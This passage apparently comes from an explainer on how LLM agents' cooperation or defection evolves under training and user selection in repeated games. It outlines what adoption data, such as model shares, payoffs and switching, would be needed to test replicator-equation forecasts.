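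If half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, the average cooperation rate is the same as if every agent cooperated at random half the time. But a partner that remembers past moves can learn to avoid being exploited by the constant defectors, whereas the random agents' past moves don't help it predict their next ones.

Training and selection can also lead to opposite outcomes in the same kind of game. The models that Piche and colleagues trained on a repeated prisoner's dilemma drifted into defection, while selection among CoopEval's models favoured cooperation when games were repeated. Selection could spread models that already reciprocated, whereas independent training kept rewarding small steps towards greedier play. In practice, both processes happen at once, because developers retrain models while users switch between them. Each retrained model then needs a new row and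 column in the payoff table, and the old forecast may no longer apply.

### What adoption data would have to show

None of these selection studies tracks real users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, simulates 512 users who copy the model and general attitude of peers with higher payoffs, and describes its analysis as "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the end state that such copying leads to, but not how long reaching it would take. Developers may release new models long before then.

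The replicator equation predicts that the logarithm of the ratio between two models' shares changes at a rate proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Researchers could test this with adoption data. In the invented example, A earns 0.2 less than B at the start, so the ratio of A's share to B's should fall by about 2 percent in the first period.

To check whether more successful models spread, researchers would need each model's share of users over time for one kind of task, such as negotiating purchases. They would also need to know which models interacted and what users earned, measured in money rather than ratings. Records of prices, default settings and release dates would help distinguish users who switched models for better results from those who switched for other reasons. Many users never learn how well a rival's agent did, so researchers would also have to measure what users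 could see.

A fair test would estimate the payoff table and the speed of switching from early data, then forecast each model's later share. The forecast would have to beat both a forecast of no change and one based on price alone. The strongest evidence would come from a platform that showed comparative results to a random half of its users. If users choose models by performance, that half should switch faster to the models that earn more.
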